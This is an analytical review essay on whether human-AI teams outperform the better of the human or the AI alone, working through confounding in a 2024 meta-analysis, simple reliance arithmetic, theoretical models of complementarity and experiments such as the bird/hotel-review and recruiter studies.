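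In the most common mismatch among studies that gave enough information, researchers told participants how accurate the model was on held-out data, but its accuracy on the items in the experiment was different. Participants who trusted the instructions could be wrong about how good the AI was, and perhaps about whether it was better than they were.

These problems do not change the finding that teams scored below the AI alone. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised comparison of people with and without an AI shows a real effect on accuracy. But the missing information undermines the explanation that people were biased or bad at judging when to rely on the AI. In an experiment where the AI leads, part of the loss may occur because participants had no way of knowing that the AI was more accurate.

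It is less clear that this confounds the comparison between the two groups of experiments. A flaw that nearly all of them share can't explain why the groups differ, though it may affect the size of the difference. It would be a confounder only if experiments where the AI leads were worse specified than those where humans lead, and nobody has coded the pooled experiments for this. One pooled experiment, Bansal, is among the 7 that Hullman and colleagues coded as well specified. It is also the largest source of effect sizes with feedback, so the advantage that Berger and colleagues found for feedback might partly reflect clearer instructions.

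### Whether confounding could produce the whole difference

A defender of the 2024 result can reply that a difference of 1.00 is too large to come from confounding alone. We can roughly check this with the formula c × d and the estimated shares in the table above.

Shallow models make up an estimated 15% of the comparisons where the human leads and 35% of those where the AI leads. If the two groups differed only in the type of AI (shallow, deep or simulated), and each type had its average synergy, the human-led group would average −0.13 and the AI-led group −0.24, a difference of 0.11. The same calculation gives a difference of 0.13 for the year of publication, 0.17 for the type of data and 0.22 for the type of output.

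There are no published columns from which to estimate the shares for outcome feedback, but d can be at most 81%. That would happen if all 98 effect sizes with feedback were among the 121 where the human leads. With c at 0.34, feedback could produce a difference of at most 0.28. The true difference is surely smaller, because reaching 0.28 would require that no experiment with feedback had an AI lead.

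The five figures add up to about 0.9, close to the observed difference of 1.00, but this sum counts some effects more than once. Type of data overlaps heavily with type of output, and probably with type of model. Each feature's average synergy also includes some of the effect of who leads, which is why relative accuracy accounted for a third or more of these differences in the table. With the overlap removed and a realistic figure for feedback, the coded features might explain a few tenths of the 1.00. A joint regression could replace this guess with an estimate.

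The effect of features that nobody has coded is harder to bound. A feature present in 90% of the experiments where the human leads and 10% of those where the AI leads would have to change synergy by 1.25 to produce the whole difference. That is more than the gap between numeric and image data (1.15), the widest within any single moderator in the supplement. Several weaker features could produce it together, but they would all have to be correlated with who leads. Confounding has therefore probably inflated the difference, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

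Any difference that remains after accounting for these confounders may still not be caused by relative accuracy itself. Cabrera, Perer and Hong's comparison of hotel reviews with bird photographs avoids most of them, and synergy still changed sign between the two tasks. But one task used text and the other images, and people may notice things in a bird photograph that the model misses, while having little to add to its classification of a review. In that case, people's knowledge of birds would explain both their lead over the model and the team's gain.

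## What an accuracy gap implies in theory

People's knowledge of birds is one explanation for why synergy changed sign between the hotel reviews and the bird photographs. But because of how synergy is defined, it can also change sign between two tasks when people use the AI the same way in both.

### The comparator changes with the leader

Synergy compares the team with whichever of the human or the AI is more accurate alone. If that is the human, synergy measures whether the AI's advice improved the person's answers, which is why the separate model that Vaccaro and colleagues fitted to those experiments gave 0.39 for both synergy and augmentation. It measures whether the person improved on the AI's answers when the AI is more accurate.

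These two tests are not equally hard when a person makes the final decision. Someone who ignores the AI scores exactly H, so synergy is zero if they are more accurate than the AI, and negative by the full accuracy gap if the AI is more accurate. Someone who always copies the AI gets zero synergy if the AI is more accurate, but participants may not know that it is.

Augmentation, where people do better with an AI than without one, is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than they are. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, this accuracy gap was the main reason people improved in many studies. They could have improved just by always following the AI.

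### Counting the disagreements

We can see how much of the pattern is arithmetic by sorting the questions in a two-option task into four groups. Let a be the percentage of questions that the person and the AI would both get right alone, b the percentage that only the person would get right, and c the percentage that only the AI would get right. Both would get the rest wrong. The person's accuracy is then H = a + b and the AI's is A = a + c, so relative accuracy, H − A, is b − c.

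Next, let s be the rate at which the person follows the AI when only the AI is right, and r the rate at which they follow it when only they are right. A high s means that the person accepts useful corrections, and a high r means that they accept harmful ones. The team's score is:

T = a + b(1 − r) + cs

This relies on a few assumptions:

- The person keeps any answer that they share with the AI. In a two-option task, if both are wrong they have chosen the same wrong option, so the AI's answer gives the person no reason to reconsider. With more options, they can be wrong in different ways, and the disagreement might lead the person to the right answer.
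- The AI does not change the person's own judgement. In reality, people may think less carefully when an answer is already on the screen. Where they see it from the start, as in most of the 2024 data, b and c describe what they would have answered without it.

Augmentation is then cs − br, the useful corrections accepted minus the harmful ones accepted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows more generally that the gain over the human alone equals the value the AI's information would have if the person used it optimally, minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person does worse with the AI than alone.

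### Identical reliance, a gain and a loss

Suppose people accept half of the useful corrections (s = 0.5) and a fifth of the harmful ones (r = 0.2). If a = 60, b = 20 and c = 10, the human alone scores 80% and the AI alone 70%. The team scores 60 + 16 + 5 = 81%, a synergy of +1 point.

If we swap b and c, the human scores 70% and the AI 80%. The team then scores 60 + 8 + 10 = 78%, a synergy of −2 points. People tell the AI's correct answers from its mistakes equally well in both cases, but synergy is positive only in the case where they are more accurate than the AI.

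To find when this happens in general, let L be the larger of b and c, and S the smaller. The two synergies are:

human leads: Ss − Lr

AI leads: S(1 − r) − L(1 − s)

Subtracting the second from the first gives (L − S)(1 − s − r). In the example this is 10 × 0.3, or 3 points. Synergy is higher where the human leads whenever s + r is below 1, meaning that people follow the AI less than half the time when its useful and harmful corrections are weighted equally.

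If people follow the AI more often than that, the contrast reverses. In the invented example at the start, where the team scored 78%, s was 0.67 and r was 0.57, a sum of 1.24. The AI led by 10 points and synergy was −2. If b and c were swapped, the human would lead by 10 points and synergy would be about −4.4, because people who follow the AI this often give up many of their own correct answers.

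The pooled results suggest that s + r is probably below 1, but they can't establish it. Where the AI led, the average team finished about 58% of the way from the human's score to the AI's. If people were not selective, this would be the rate at which they followed the AI. Any selectivity implies a lower rate, because some of the improvement comes from choosing well. With the shares in the example above, a difference of 0.1 between s and r would imply a rate of 43%.

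### What a joint gain requires

The arithmetic explains why synergy would be higher where the human leads, but not why it would be positive. If people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong (s = r), the team's score is a weighted average of H and A, with weight s on the AI. That average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so synergy is never positive, though it is less negative where the human leads if people favour their own answers. Vaccaro and colleagues note of their own result that there could be no synergy if teams merely averaged the human's and the AI's performance.

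When the human is more accurate than the AI, the team beats the human alone only if s/r exceeds b/c. Here s and r are the shares of useful and harmful corrections that people accept, c is the share of cases where only the AI is right, and b is the share where only the human is right. In the example, s/r is 2.5 and b/c is 2, so the team gains. If people accepted 30% of the harmful corrections instead of 20%, the team would score 79%, one point less than the person alone. When the AI is more accurate, the team beats the AI alone only if (1 − r)/(1 − s) exceeds c/b. If c/b is 2 and r is still 0.2, people would have to accept more than 60% of the useful corrections.

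Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where humans are more accurate than the AI, and these gains therefore require selective reliance. They suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. In the accounting, this means that the difference between s and r is larger when b exceeds c.

Their main example, the experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, seems to fit this. Suppose each task had two options and people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. In the bird task (human 81%, AI 73%, team 90%), only the AI would be right on about 14% of questions, and people would have had to accept at least 65% of those corrections to reach 90%. In the hotel-review task (human 55%, AI 73%, team 69%), people who accepted 65% of the useful corrections must also have followed the AI on about half the questions where only they were right, or they would have scored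 more than 69%. Participants therefore seem to have been more selective with the birds than with the reviews.

But this conclusion depends on the assumption about mistakes. If people were almost never right about the reviews the AI got wrong, they had few correct answers of their own to lose, and the same s and r could fit both tasks. This would be surprising, since guessing between two options would be right about half the time.

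### How the size of the gap matters

We can rewrite the formulas to separate the effect of selectivity from that of the accuracy gap. Let D be the percentage of questions on which the person and the AI disagree (b + c), let G be the accuracy gap, and let m be the average of s and r. Then:

human leads: synergy = D(s − r)/2 − Gm

AI leads: synergy = D(s − r)/2 − G(1 − m)

The first term is what the team gains by choosing well when the human and AI give different answers. The second is what it loses by giving weight to the less accurate party, and this loss grows with the accuracy gap. That weight is m (the weight on the AI) when the human is more accurate and 1 − m (the weight on the human) when the AI is more accurate. The table applies the formulas to five cases, all with a = 60, D = 30, s = 0.5 and r = 0.2.

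| Human alone | AI alone | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 65 | 82.5 | −2.5 |
| 80 | 70 | 81 | +1 |
| 75 | 75 | 79.5 | +4.5 |
| 70 | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| 65 | 85 | 76.5 | −8.5 |

Synergy is highest when the human and the AI are equally accurate, and it falls as the accuracy gap widens in either direction. It falls more slowly when the human leads because people give the AI's judgment less weight than their own. With these numbers, synergy is positive as long as the human leads by less than about 13 points or the AI leads by less than about 7.

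A small gap therefore favours synergy whether the human or the AI is more accurate, although human-led cases do better at any given gap. Average synergy across many experiments would also depend on how large their gaps were. If all the human-led experiments looked like the top row, their average synergy would be negative.

### The same condition for other kinds of error

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) derive a similar condition that does not require answers to be either right or wrong. They divide the cases into types, such as clear and blurred scans, and assume that the human and the algorithm each have a fixed average error on each type. The team's error on a type is a weighted average of the two, with weights that can differ from type to type, so it lies between them.

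In one example, a doctor and an algorithm each grade the severity of a disease from patients' records, which come in two equally common types. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Both versions below use the same weights.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
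| Version 1, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Version 1, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Version 2, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Version 2, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Version 2, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The accuracy gap and the weights are the same in both versions, but only the team in version 2 has a smaller error than the algorithm. In version 2, the doctor and the algorithm are each much better than the other on one type of record, so shifting weight between them reduces the team's error more.

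Donahue and colleagues prove that, when the algorithm leads, the team beats both parties if and only if

accuracy gap × average weight on the human < covariance of that weight with the human's advantage

The covariance measures how strongly the weight on the human rises for the types of case where the human does relatively well. In both versions, the left side is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.100 in version 1 and 0.175 in version 2, so only the second team gains. If the doctor's average error in version 2 were 0.90 instead of 0.75, with everything else unchanged, the left side would be 0.20 and the gain would disappear.

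If the human is more accurate, the same inequality applies with the weight on the algorithm. Which party is more accurate matters in this model only because people may give themselves a different weight from the one they give the algorithm.

The team therefore cannot beat both parties if their errors are the same on every type of case, if the weights never change, or if one party is at least as good as the other on every type. Because of the last condition, even perfectly selective people cannot achieve a joint gain when the AI is better on every type. For the same reason, any team that beats both parties must do worse than the unaided human on at least one type of case. For example, in version 2, the doctor's error on type 2 records rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

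The difference between the two parties' errors has to vary across cases, but both can find the same cases difficult. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on type 1 cases (errors of 1.48 for the doctor and 0.53 for the algorithm) than on type 2 cases (0.02 and 0.47), and the team's average error is still 0.45.

### The best possible combination

The models so far take people's behaviour as given. We can also ask how much a statistician could gain by combining human and AI answers optimally. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this using 4,800 images blurred with varying amounts of noise. People and several neural networks classified the images, and the people also rated their confidence. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence scores of two people, two networks, or one of each.

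The model treats each classifier as giving every possible label a noisy score. A classifier's strength, q, is how far the correct label's score stands above the others on average, in units of the noise. If the human has strength q₁, the network has q₂, and their noise has correlation ρ, the strength of the best combination satisfies:

q² = (q₁² + q₂² − 2ρq₁q₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If the network is stronger, subtracting q₂² leaves the human's contribution, (q₁ − ρq₂)²/(1 − ρ²). This contribution shrinks as the gap grows and reaches zero when the human's strength is ρ times the network's. The formula is symmetric, so the same holds with the roles reversed if the human is stronger.

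Steyvers and colleagues found that the correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. People and networks make different mistakes, which is why combining them is useful. For their theoretical predictions, they set the human-network correlation at 0.33. In a two-option task, this value gives the following results:

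- If both score 75%, the best combination scores 79.6%, a gain of 4.6 points.
- If one scores 80% and the other 70%, it scores 81.1%, a gain of 1.1 points.
- If one scores 85% and the other 65%, it still scores 85.0%, which is practically no gain.

A 10-point accuracy gap removes about three quarters of the possible gain even with an ideal combination, and a 20-point gap removes nearly all of it. People who make the final decision will usually do worse than the ideal combination because they don't know the correlation or the strengths.

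Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter test than synergy. They count a human-network pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of networks. With their correlations, if the weaker party scores 70% on a two-option task, the stronger party must score below about 77% if it is the network, or about 75% if it is the human, for the pair to meet this standard. They also tested the effect of the accuracy gap directly in 320 comparisons with different levels of noise and training. When a network was much weaker than the people, as the older AlexNet model was, pairing it with a person did not always beat pairing two people.

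### Equal accuracy does not guarantee a gain

A team might choose between human and AI answers based on confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as the first of two requirements for a joint gain. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that calibration alone does not guarantee such a gain.

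One theorem concerns fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. If such a rule never does worse than the *least* accurate party, whatever the task, then it essentially always follows the same party.

A sensible rule can fail, as this made-up example of 100 cases shows. The table gives the probability each party assigns to "yes".

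| Cases | Human | AI | Correct answer | Who is right alone | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | yes | both | yes (right) |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | no | only the AI | yes (wrong) |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | no | only the human | yes (wrong) |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | yes | neither | no (wrong) |

Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the human gives "yes" a probability of 80% in 75 cases, and the answer is "yes" in 60 of them. Each party alone is right in 75 cases. A team that follows the more confident party or averages the two probabilities is right in only 60. If the team knew that the answer is always "no" when the parties disagree, it would be right in 90.

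The accuracy gap here is zero and the possible gain is 15 points, yet two natural rules lose 15 points. Each party's confidence is accurate on average, but not in the cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either independent predictions or data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the correct answers. They make an exception for a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because that prediction is always right and can safely override the other party's.

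This worst-case result shows that every such rule fails on some task, not that it fails on typical tasks. The example is contrived because the more confident party is wrong every time the two disagree. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, when two people disagreed, the more confident one was more likely to be right.

### Uncertainty about the AI

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a decision maker who has their own estimate of some quantity and also sees the AI's estimate. They know how the two estimates are related, but not how closely the AI's estimate follows the truth. They want a rule that is never worse than using their own estimate, for any AI quality they consider possible, and is sometimes better.

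If the decision maker knew the AI's quality, almost any new information from it would help. Without this knowledge, what matters most is how the errors of the two are related. If they are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to overestimate when the person underestimates, then a small adjustment towards the AI is guaranteed to help as long as the AI is at least somewhat informative. If they are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain exists only if

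γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that the decision maker considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. The more similar the errors are, the more accurate the AI has to be, or the less accurate the human. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the human alone only when the human's estimates were noisier than the AI's.

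Byun and Wilder compare the team with the human alone, so their result is about augmentation. It suggests that cautious people whose errors resemble the AI's can count on improving only where the AI is more accurate than they are. Even then, the team may not outperform the AI alone, so the improvement need not be synergy. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation.

They then measured error correlations for forecasts by people and by models of the GPT-5 family. On 43 social science survey experiments, people predicted effect sizes much better than the model (mean squared errors of 0.0104 and 0.0285), and the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.22. Recalibrating the human forecasts reduced their error to 0.00524, and combining them with the model's forecasts reduced it by about another 3%, to 0.00510. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events,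 the model was slightly more accurate than people (0.451 against 0.514). But the error correlation was 0.96, and the combination was no better than the recalibrated human forecasts alone (0.154 for both).

The human and the model were closer in accuracy on ForecastBench, but only the other dataset showed an improvement. However, the ForecastBench errors are oddly high. If the yes-or-no questions were scored in the usual way, both the human and the model did worse than someone who always answered 50%, whose error would be 0.25. Their errors may be similar simply because neither predicted the outcomes well.

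Byun and Wilder also changed the model's instructions to try to make its errors less similar to people's, for example by asking it to reason against the conventional view. The correlation between the model's errors and people's became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks.

### Estimates that the team can average

When a task has two options, the team must pick one of them, but with numerical estimates it can choose a number between the person's and the AI's. For example, if the correct value is 100 and a person estimates 90 while the AI estimates 120, their average of 105 is closer than either estimate.

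Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this distinction to argue for a stricter benchmark than the better party's average score. The benchmark takes the better of the two answers in each case and averages their scores. A team that only chooses between the two answers can never beat it. In the example where the team scored 81%, this benchmark is 90%, the share of questions that at least one party got right.

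Ferrario defends the stricter benchmark for medical diagnosis and other settings where individual errors matter, but accepts that the usual one may be enough when the alternative is to have either the human or the AI handle every case alone. The usual benchmark is more relevant here, since a hospital that could pick the better answer in every case would already know the correct diagnoses.

For numerical estimates, Ferrario derives the weight on the human that minimises the team's squared error. If both parties are right on average, with typical errors of e₁ for the human and e₂ for the AI and a correlation of ρ between them, the formula becomes:

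best weight on the human = (e₂² − ρe₁e₂) / (e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂)

The team can beat both parties only if this weight lies between 0 and 1, which happens when the correlation ρ is smaller than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger one. If the human is typically off by 20 and the AI by 10, ρ must be below 0.5. The limit is the same if the human is off by 10 and the AI by 20.

People rarely know the best weights for combining human and AI estimates, and a simple average needs a smaller accuracy gap than the best weights do to beat the better party. If the two parties' errors are uncorrelated, the average is more accurate only if the worse party's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better party's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 1.46 times.

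Teams that gave numerical answers did badly in the 2024 meta-analysis, with a synergy of −0.81 across 24 effect sizes. This does not contradict the theory, because the AI's lead over the humans was among the largest in the data, at about 1.7 standard deviations (the teams scored 0.91 above the humans and 0.77 below the AI). Averaging probably can't help much across a gap this large, although the effect size g does not convert directly into a ratio of errors.

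### Who leads, or how close they are

There are two competing explanations of the 2024 result. One is that the identity of the leader matters, because people who are better than the AI know when to follow it. The other is that closeness matters, because two parties of similar accuracy have more to offer each other. These make different predictions:

| | If the leader matters | If closeness matters |
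|---|---|---|
| Human leads by a lot | gain | little gain, or a loss |
| Human leads slightly | gain | gain |
| AI leads slightly | loss | gain |
| AI leads by a lot | loss | loss |

Theory gives more support to the idea that team gains depend on how close the human and AI are in accuracy than to the idea that they depend on which is more accurate. In the models of Donahue and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and Ferrario, the conditions for a gain become harder to meet as the gap grows, and they are the same or nearly the same whichever party is ahead. Even if it matters who is ahead, the gain cannot keep growing with the human's lead, because a person who is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from any AI.

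But closeness alone cannot explain the pooled contrast, because the human-led experiments in the 2024 data were no closer than the AI-led ones. The AI's average lead was about 1.3 standard deviations and the human's about 1.7. If the AI's scores had no spread, which would have exaggerated the differences, both leads were roughly 1.1. The two groups should show similar synergy if only closeness mattered, but their synergy differs by about 1.

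The accounting can produce a difference without any change in people's behaviour, but it does not easily explain the size of the gain where humans lead. Suppose people disagreed with the AI equally often and were equally selective in both groups. The pooled averages then fit the formulas only if people followed the AI in about 11% of disagreements. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people would also have to disagree with the AI on more than half of all questions, even if they never accepted a harmful correction. With the smaller gaps of 1.1, these figures become about 15% and 37%.

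It is more plausible that people followed the AI more often than this, and that the human-led experiments involved more selective reliance or more disagreement. Disagreement may have been more common because humans lead more often in tasks with several answer categories, where two parties can differ in more ways. In these tasks, a person can also still find the right answer when both the person and the AI were wrong at first. The calculation also treats averages over very different experiments as if they described a single experiment, and errors in measuring human accuracy affect both the gap and synergy.

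The comparison of birds and hotel reviews doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the task where people led also had the smaller gap. People led by 8 points on the birds, and the AI led by 18 on the reviews. Tasks with a large human lead or a small AI lead would help separate them, because the predictions differ there.

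## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the AI or of the human

Experiments can avoid most of the differences between studies by keeping the task, the screen and the pay the same and changing only the AI's accuracy. Few do exactly this, but several come close. In one of these, people achieved joint gains with an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

### What a controlled comparison isolates

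If a researcher randomly assigns participants to a strong or a weak AI within one experiment, both groups share the features that might confound a meta-regression, such as the type of data, the answer format and the kind of participant. They also share features that nobody recorded. Scores are on the same scale, so a gain of 5 points means the same in every condition.

When the AI is more accurate than the person, synergy is the team's score minus the AI's, so improving the AI raises the benchmark. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and they accept half of the useful corrections and a fifth of the harmful ones. With an AI that is 75% accurate, the team scores 77.8%, a synergy of +2.8 points. With an AI that is 85% accurate, the team scores 80.7% and synergy drops to −4.4, even though the person accepts corrections at the same rates. A fall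 in synergy after an upgrade therefore doesn't show that people used the better AI badly, and to judge that we also have to look at the team's own score.

Changing the AI may also change the kinds of mistakes it makes, how much they overlap with the person's, and how people work. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites research in which the design of the collaboration affected how people judged their own abilities and whether they used knowledge that the AI lacked.

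Human accuracy is harder to vary than AI accuracy because researchers can't randomly assign skill. They usually change the task or recruit different people, and either choice brings back some of the confounding the experiment was supposed to remove.

### One AI accuracy, three tasks

The comparison of hotel reviews and birds comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 crowdworkers and randomly assigned each to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 25 people in each combination. Participants worked without an AI, saw its predictions, or saw its predictions along with "behaviour descriptions", short notes on where the AI tends to fail.

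Each participant classified 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another, for an overall accuracy of 73% (22 of 30). But Cabrera and colleagues told participants that it was 90% accurate. They wanted to imitate an AI that people would want to use, and an experiment with both a true accuracy of 90% and groups of items that the AI often got wrong would have been too long.

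In the third task, people sorted satellite images into ten classes, such as glaciers, clouds and golf courses. They scored about 90% alone, roughly 17 points higher than the AI, compared with a lead of 8 points in the bird task. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between the three conditions (p = 0.53), which suggests that a joint gain depends on more than whether the human or the AI is more accurate. People who saw the AI's predictions did a few points better on the ordinary images, where the AI was nearly always right, but they did not score higher overall.

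The result fits the idea that a team's gain depends on how close the human and the AI are in accuracy. It could also be explained more simply, because people who already score 90% have little left to gain. With fewer than 30 participants per condition, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

For the other two tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues quote team scores of 69% (reviews) and 90% (birds), which appear to come from people who also read the behaviour descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues estimate that those people outscored people without an AI by 6 to 22 points on the reviews and by 0 to 16 points on the birds. The midpoints, 14 and 8, match the gains implied by the quoted scores to within a point. Predictions alone did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

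So the joint gain on the birds belongs to people who had read, for example, that the AI confuses red-headed with red-bellied woodpeckers 80% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues used this task to illustrate their conjecture that people who are better than the AI also know when to trust it. The woodpeckers are evidence against that. People without any AI classified them more accurately than people who saw only the AI's predictions, so the wrong predictions must have cost participants answers that they would have got right alone. Being more accurate than the AI did not protect them. (They had been misinformed about its accuracy, so following it was not unreasonable.)

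The descriptions did not make people selective about when to follow the AI in the review task either. A review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right 20% of the time on some kind of review, reversing its answers makes them right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the two groups described would have got 87% right (26 of 30) without reading any reviews, but the participants scored 69%. Their accuracy in the two groups did not improve measurably, and the gain came from following the AI more on the ordinary reviews.

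The tasks differed in data type and answer format as well as in human accuracy. The review task had two possible answers and the bird and satellite-image tasks had ten, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these features from the effect of relative accuracy.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua kept the task the same and varied the AI's accuracy. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, and asked each to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a maths score, so he knew which applicants were above the threshold.

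One group of recruiters had no AI. The other three groups each had an AI with an accuracy of about 75%, about 85%, or more than 99%, and read the figure in their instructions. The two less accurate AIs were real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment. The recruiters first judged four applications without help and then eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, and learned after each whether they were right. They then judged the 32 applications used in the analysis, without feedback. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua had 5,184 judgements.

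The table combines the score of the recruiters without an AI with his estimates of how much each AI changed it.

| AI | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | | | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +0.4 | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | +2.1 | −10.6 | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | +12.5 | about −15 | 19 |

An AI that was 10 points more accurate did not improve the recruiters' decisions. Dell'Acqua concludes that the stronger AI made them less accurate than the weaker one, but the evidence for this is weak. The 1-point difference in the table could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The p-value implies that the true difference lies roughly between 4 points in favour of the weaker AI and 2 points in favour of the stronger one. Dell'Acqua also scored each judgement on a ten-point scale that takes the recruiter's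 confidence into account, and on that measure the weaker AI's advantage was 0.21 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a good AI makes people careless. In his model, a person can either make an effort and be certain of the right answer or accept the AI's judgement. Suppose the effort is worth it only if the person would otherwise be less than 80% sure. If a weak AI leaves them 75% sure, they check the case and get it right. If a better AI leaves them 85% sure, they accept its answer and are wrong 15% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions. The model assumes that effort guarantees a correct answer, which is far from true of recruiters who score 72% on their own. Dell'Acqua says that a more realistic model would still have a trade-off between the AI's quality and human effort.

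The recruiters spent about 10 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than without AI, a large effect compared with its uncertainty, but they did not open significantly more sections of the application. They may have spent the extra time thinking harder, or hesitating over advice they didn't trust.

Carelessness cannot explain why recruiters with the stronger AI scored 10.6 points below the AI alone, because accepting every recommendation without looking would have given them 85%. To score 74.4%, they must have rejected at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100 applications, and more if they also corrected some of the AI's mistakes. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) makes this point and concludes that, for simple predictions like these, removing the recruiters would be better than keeping them alert.

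Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of the AI. The stronger AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have influenced the recruiters as much as the figures did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

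The AI scored higher than the recruiters in all three conditions, by about 3, 13 and 27 points, and synergy fell as its lead grew. This agrees with the pooled finding that synergy is negative when the AI is better, and adds that the loss depends on the size of the lead. Dell'Acqua did not test an AI that was worse than the recruiters, so his experiment can't show whether synergy would change sign. The recruiters also gained unusually little from the stronger AI, moving 17% of the way from their own score to the AI's, compared with about 58% in the pooled experiments where the AI is better.

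### How much selectivity a better AI demands

A stronger AI is harder to improve on. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, compare leaving a task to the AI with letting a person decide with its advice. Their model assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In the notation used for the theory above, where people accept a share s of useful corrections and a share r of harmful ones, Fügener and colleagues prove that the AI alone beats the team if

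[A / (1 − A)] / [H / (1 − H)] > (1 − r) / (1 − s)

When the person's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated, the left side equals c/b, so this condition is the same as the earlier one for beating a more accurate AI. The right side measures how much more often the person ignores wrong advice than right advice.

For the recruiters, who are right 72.3% of the time alone, the left side is 1.15 with the 75% AI and 2.17 with the 85% AI. They would have to ignore wrong advice only slightly more often than right advice to beat the weaker AI, but more than twice as often to beat the stronger one. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they would have to ignore wrong advice about 38 times as often as right advice.

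People who reject 80% of the harmful corrections and 50% of the useful ones have a ratio of 1.6, so they would be more accurate than the weaker AI and less accurate than the stronger one.

### An AI about as accurate as people

If the accuracy gap makes synergy hard to achieve, a team should have the best chance of it when the AI is as accurate as the person. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) deliberately chose such an AI in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They observed that in earlier studies, explanations of the AI's recommendations had improved team performance only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. They wanted to know whether explanations could also help a team outperform both the person and the AI.

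In experiments on three datasets, human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and did not increase the teams' gain.

Both results follow from the earlier formula for synergy when the AI is more accurate than the human, D(s − r)/2 − G(1 − m). When the accuracy gap G is close to zero, the second term nearly disappears, and explanations that raise s and r equally leave the first unchanged. But when the AI leads by 20 points, the same explanations can still help. If they raise the average acceptance rate m from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss in the second term falls from 12 points to 8, so the team improves by 4 points even though people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. This would explain why explanations seemed to help in the earlier studies.

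Bansal and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they can show that gains occur when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, but not that equal accuracy causes the gains. A gain also depends on how much the human's and the AI's mistakes overlap.

*You complete me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022) reports online experiments in which participants identified objects with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant's expertise ranged from completely overlapping with the participant's to perfectly complementary, according to a summary by the research institute TRI.

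As in the example of the doctor and the algorithm, complementary strengths can allow a joint gain even when the accuracy gap stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also changed the wording of the AI's explanations and found that the wording could guide people to rely on the AI appropriately.

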